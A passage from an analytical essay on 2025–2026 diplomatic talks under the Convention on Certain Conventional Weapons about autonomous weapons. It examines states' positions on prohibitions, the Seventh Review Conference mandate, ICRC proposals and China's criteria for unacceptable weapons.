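The report also affirms that complying with IHL requires human control and judgement. Italy noted at the preparatory meeting that people may exercise these "directly or indirectly", so control could consist mostly of decisions made before launch. The Chair said that the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". This requirement preserves part of the purpose of the predictability clause, but it is vaguer than a list of four properties.

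The elements are not binding. The Group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference consider and endorse them, without prejudging the nature of any instrument, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but still called the result a solid basis and asked for a mandate to negotiate.

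### Support for negotiations

The number of states willing to negotiate grew even as the text became weaker. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text of 12 May a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 CCW parties, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). After the September session Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW parties. It considered the final report a sufficient foundation for negotiations despite the cuts.

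The seventy parties made up about 55% of the 128, but one objection was enough to stop them. At the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025. This vote is a looser measure of support because a state can vote for such a resolution without wanting to negotiate from a particular draft.

### The Seventh Review Conference

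The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed launching negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The fullest account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter article published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Much of the bargaining was private, and some of Løvold's account of it relies on what delegates said in the corridors.

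The mandate changed roughly as follows:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.
- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that the parties have not agreed. The alternatives included "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". The new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".
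- On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what this was, since the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols of its own.
- Overnight, this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
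- At about two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both expressions that were removed in the last step. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text during the week, but the final objections he describes came from Russia.

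The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. The instrument could still become a binding protocol if every party eventually accepts one. But the mandate omits the wording "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have committed the parties to including some version of both tiers. Without it, they could fulfil the mandate with a text that prohibits nothing.

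## Why do states disagree about the prohibition?

States disagree about the first tier mainly because they disagree about whether existing law is enough. According to the United Nations transcript, the Philippines described two camps during the GGE's September 2026 session. One regards IHL as the only law that should govern autonomous weapons, and the other thinks the weapons are complex enough to need further rules. The ICRC and several campaign groups would go further than most states in either camp by banning some weapons that armies could sometimes use lawfully.

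### States that consider existing law sufficient

Russia has been the most direct, saying at the preparatory meeting for the review conference that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript. It argued that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that such weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm. Russia agreed that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

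The argument that autonomous weapons could reduce harm is a weak objection to the first tier, because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is unlikely to spare civilians. The argument would matter if the ban were vague enough to cover useful weapons too, or if it discouraged armies from developing them. India has a similar worry and asked that new rules neither impede legitimate research nor stigmatise the technology.

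Changes to the draft might not have persuaded Russia. It also rejected work on explosive weapons in populated areas at the same meeting, again because it considers the existing rules sufficient.

The United States accepts much of the first tier as long as it restates existing law. In the GGE, it objected to the ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited, calling it unclear and duplicative. It could work with both concepts, but opposed "creating a new prohibition that is already covered by existing prohibitions". A ban that existing law already covers is not really new, so the concern seems to be that lawyers tend to assume different words mean different things. If a second text bans roughly what IHL bans, but in other words, another government may conclude that it requires something extra.

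The United States also said that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system. It wanted the text to link testing to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, it had rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A careful commander could meet that standard before launch even if nobody could intervene afterwards. By September the United States had accepted a text with both "control" and "human judgment", and later praised the paragraphs containing those terms.

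Türkiye did the most to limit the legal effect of the final report. Shortly before the last round of talks, it stated for the record that the elements do not create new obligations or expand existing ones, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as referring only to obligations that a state already has. It added that accepting the wording did not mean acknowledging the rules as settled customary law. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so custom is the main way many of those rules could bind it. It also opposes using the Group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

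India wanted the prohibitions to cover only use, as IHL prohibitions generally do. But it was willing to work on the paragraph about manufacture if the text again allowed research for countermeasures and training. At the preparatory meeting, it favoured further deliberation, in which states could also compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Israel stressed that the report does not prejudge the nature of its recommendations. It offered to continue the "constructive discussion" but did not ask for negotiations.

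### The circularity objection

The case against the first tier can be set out as a short argument:

1. IHL already forbids armed forces to use a weapon that they cannot use in compliance with IHL.
2. The first tier forbids the use of those weapons and nothing else.
3. A rule that forbids only what is already unlawful creates no new obligation.
4. So the first tier creates no new obligation.

Almost by definition, IHL already forbids the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with it. If the first tier covers nothing else, it creates no new obligation. But such a rule may still be useful, so this argument alone does not show that the ban is pointless.

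The CCW has restated general law before. The ICRC pointed out in the GGE that Article 3 of the convention's amended protocol on mines repeats general rules of IHL, while Articles 4 to 7 add specific ones. Ireland called IHL "a floor, not a ceiling" and noted that the same protocol contains engineering requirements that general IHL does not clearly impose. For example, an anti-personnel mine must produce a metal detector signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron. This precedent supports restating general law to introduce specific rules, but it gives less support to a text that has lost most of its specific rules.

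Until 3 September 2026, supporters could also reply that the draft covered more than use, because it would have barred states from making, stockpiling or transferring the weapons. Türkiye agreed that this was a new obligation and asked the Chair to delete it for that reason. It argued that IHL governs use, and that bans on making weapons come from treaties negotiated for the purpose, such as those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions. It did not want a non-binding text to set rules for defence procurement and industrial policy. France preferred to keep the paragraph but soften it to say that states "shall refrain from" these activities. It acknowledged that experts still had to work out how to protect research and the development of countermeasures.

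Türkiye's examples partly support its opponents, because they show that states have repeatedly banned the making of a weapon once they decided that general IHL was not enough. But the Chair removed the paragraph, so this counterargument does not apply to the text the Group adopted.

Another reply is that common wording commits governments to the same reading of IHL. The phrase "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" does little to achieve this, since each government can decide for itself which weapons are incapable. A test of whether a weapon's effects can be anticipated and limited would have done more, but it seems to have been removed from the text on the last night, although press and campaign accounts do not mention this. Brazil said at the preparatory meeting that the report fell short of recognising the existing prohibition of weapons whose effects cannot be "anticipated or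 limited". The ICRC said that a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons had found broad support but was not retained. States still have an agreed description of autonomous weapons and an agreed statement that control and human judgement are necessary, but they seem to have no agreed test for when a weapon's effects make its use unlawful.

A ban could also bind states that are not party to Additional Protocol I, which include India, Israel, Pakistan, Türkiye and the United States. Customary law already forbids them to use inherently indiscriminate weapons, but they may dispute which other rules are customary. A CCW protocol would settle this for every state that joined it, but the 2026 elements do not because they are not binding. A non-binding text can still sometimes serve as evidence of what states accept as customary law, and Türkiye's statement was evidently meant to prevent the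 elements from being used this way.

Finally, a clear ban could guide the government lawyers who review new weapons. On the last evening, the text still contained a paragraph on legal reviews, which Türkiye understood as leaving each state to follow its own obligations. But the final report omits both the review of modified systems and the predictability requirement. A reviewer who already knew IHL would learn fairly little from the first tier as adopted. The circularity objection is therefore much stronger against the final report than against the July draft.

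### States that want a binding treaty

Austria, Brazil and many other states want the CCW to negotiate rules based on the two tiers. In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland proposed settling the remaining disputes during those negotiations, in a working paper they submitted on behalf of 42 parties, including Austria, France, Germany and Pakistan.

The paper asks for an "instrument" without specifying that it should be legally binding, and its sponsors differ on whether it should be. Brazil wants a binding protocol. Switzerland does too, but would accept a mix of legally and politically binding parts. Norway wants the mandate to leave room for practical guidelines as well. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but was ready to discuss alternatives.

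Pakistan gave the most developed argument for rules more specific than general IHL. It told the GGE that commanders cannot judge a weapon's effects in advance without predictability and reliability, and that nobody can establish responsibility afterwards without traceability and explainability.

Türkiye inadvertently supported part of this argument. It wanted weaker language on accountability because, it said, the law on individual criminal responsibility is not fully settled when a system selects and attacks a target without human intervention. The Chair replied that the text included terms such as traceability precisely because of this difficulty.

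Austria's main argument at the preparatory meeting was that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine international law. It said another mandate for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues.

There is good evidence that national readings of IHL differ. The ICRC would probably class the hypothetical truck-hunting drone described earlier, which retrains itself in the field, as indiscriminate by nature. Lawyers who followed the American approach might approve it for use in an empty desert, because they would ask only whether a commander could comply with the rules on attack there. Under Russia's approach, each government would also decide how much human control the drone needed. One state could therefore ban the drone while another bought it, with both sincerely believing they were following IHL.

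States even disagree about the report they just adopted. At the preparatory meeting, Spain said that the report followed the two-tier approach, while Cuba regretted that it did not. Such disagreements also show the weakness of Austria's remedy. A treaty adopted by consensus would need wording that Austria, Russia and the United States all accept, and the easiest wording to agree on is often vague. The treaty would reduce disagreement only if it included specific tests, such as a requirement that people can predict how the weapon selects targets. Varella reports that Belgium warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

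The evidence is also limited to what diplomats have said. Austria did not cite a weapon that one state had approved and another had rejected on legal grounds, and such cases would be hard to find because states publish little about their weapons reviews. India and the United States want states to share information about their practice voluntarily. This could reveal how much states' interpretations differ, but it would not oblige any state to change its own.

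Singapore said a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons stayed outside it.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC has wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people since 2021. In August 2026 it proposed wording that would prohibit developing or using a weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover a weapon whose target profile, meaning the set of features it treats as a target, otherwise represented a person. The wording closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines.

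A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would outlaw any that search for human outlines or body heat, even on a battlefield without civilians. It would still allow a weapon that recognises tanks, even if the attack killed the crew inside.

The ICRC argues that a person's legal status can change very quickly. A soldier is a lawful target until he surrenders or a wound takes him out of the fight, and a weapon may have to interpret a gesture to recognise this. A tank, by contrast, usually remains a military objective for as long as it exists. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against people would not pose a significant risk of violations. It also expects some of these weapons to reach police forces, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire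 or modify them.

Human Rights Watch adds that these weapons raise problems of algorithmic bias and human dignity. Stop Killer Robots told the GGE that a ban should be part of the response to systems that reproduce sexism, racism and ableism. For instance, a system trained mostly on images of healthy young men might mistake a crutch for a rifle.

Opponents can reply that IHL allows attacks on enemy combatants, and that a significant risk of violations does not make every use illegal. For example, an army might use such a weapon against a trench in an area that all civilians had left months earlier. The United States wanted the report to affirm that the rules on attack apply regardless of the technology, which leaves little room for a special ban on one way of killing soldiers. Opponents can also point out that artillery shells cannot recognise a surrender either, and that in a case Nathan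 G. Wood imagines, a drone that recognises armed soldiers kills fewer civilians than a bomb would.

States also disagree for military reasons. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so armies want drones that can finish an attack alone. Türkiye asked the Group not to discourage AI models that resist jamming. Under the ICRC's ban, a jammed drone could continue towards a vehicle but not towards a soldier on foot, so the ban would most disadvantage an army facing mainly infantry.

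These are good reasons to doubt that existing IHL already bans all such weapons, but the ICRC presents its proposal as an addition to IHL, so it does not rely on that claim. Unlike artillery or Wood's drone, a weapon that searches a large area for hours may encounter people its commander never considered. States could reasonably ban the whole class as a precaution, as most did with anti-personnel mines, even though some uses would have been lawful.

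### Only military objectives by nature

For weapons that attack objects, the ICRC wants to restrict targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars, because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. Versions of the rolling text from May and December 2025 contained such a restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

The restriction would stop armies from using autonomous weapons against many targets that Article 52 of Additional Protocol I allows them to attack. For example, a bridge may become a military objective because of its location, and a school because soldiers are using it as a headquarters. Armies could still attack both with other weapons.

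How much the restriction would limit a state's military would depend on the enemy. Against a conventional army, the state could still use autonomous weapons to attack armour, air defences and ships, which are much of what armed forces use them for today. An armed group may have no tanks or radars and travel in ordinary pickup trucks, so a state fighting it could hardly use autonomous weapons. Mistakes are also most likely in this kind of conflict, because fighters and civilians drive the same vehicles.

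Even with this limit, commanders would still have to apply the proportionality rule, for instance to a tank parked beside a hospital.

### Weapons without meaningful human control

Human Rights Watch also wants an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, much as Pakistan proposed in 2023.

Some opponents object that "human control" is not a term in existing IHL. Pakistan replied in March 2026 that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet this century's challenges, not whether the words have appeared in IHL before. This is a fair answer if the Group's task is to develop the law, but it does not persuade states that only want to restate it.

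It is also unclear which weapons the ban would cover. If control means choosing the area, target type and time limit before launch, almost every weapon in service meets that standard and the ban would change little. If control means that someone must be able to intervene until the moment of attack, the ban could cover a drone whose radio link has been jammed. Türkiye insisted that control should not mean constant direct control during every phase of use.

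In its statement to the September session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch praised the draft's list of measures for human control but did not explain how many of these a weapon could lack before it became illegal.

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC were willing to start negotiations without the wider bans and add them later. Human Rights Watch said its changes "can wait for negotiations". This was sensible when a single state could block the mandate, but the same veto would apply to adding the bans later.

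### China's unacceptable weapons

China supports a prohibition in principle, but the one it described would cover almost nothing, so it does not fit easily into either camp. In a working paper submitted to the GGE in July 2022, China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, and listed five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons. It did not explicitly say that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, but that is the only sensible reading, because one of the five is lethality.

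| China's criterion | Phalanx ship-mounted gun | Truck hunter that keeps learning | Buried anti-personnel mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a lethal payload | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention during the whole task | In automatic mode | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to stop once started | No | No, if an operator can recall it | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No | No | Yes |
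| Learns and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | Possibly | No |

Even mines, which most states have banned, would not count as unacceptable under these criteria, because they do not learn. A manufacturer could also keep a learning weapon out of the category by adding a working off switch. The category would then cover only machines that teach themselves, attack indiscriminately and cannot be stopped. An army would have little reason to want a weapon that might attack its own soldiers.

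China described acceptable weapons as those that remain under human control at all times, that people can suspend at any moment, and that comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. This leaves a large gap between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. A drone that attacks only radars but cannot be recalled is not indiscriminate enough to be unacceptable, but it does not qualify as acceptable either. The 2022 paper does not settle what states should do about such weapons.

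In a short statement at the September 2026 preparatory meeting, China welcomed the GGE's report, supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate reached through "consensus-based negotiations". Those negotiations were about the mandate, so China was not calling for a treaty. It did not mention its 2022 categories or say whether it still wanted a prohibition.
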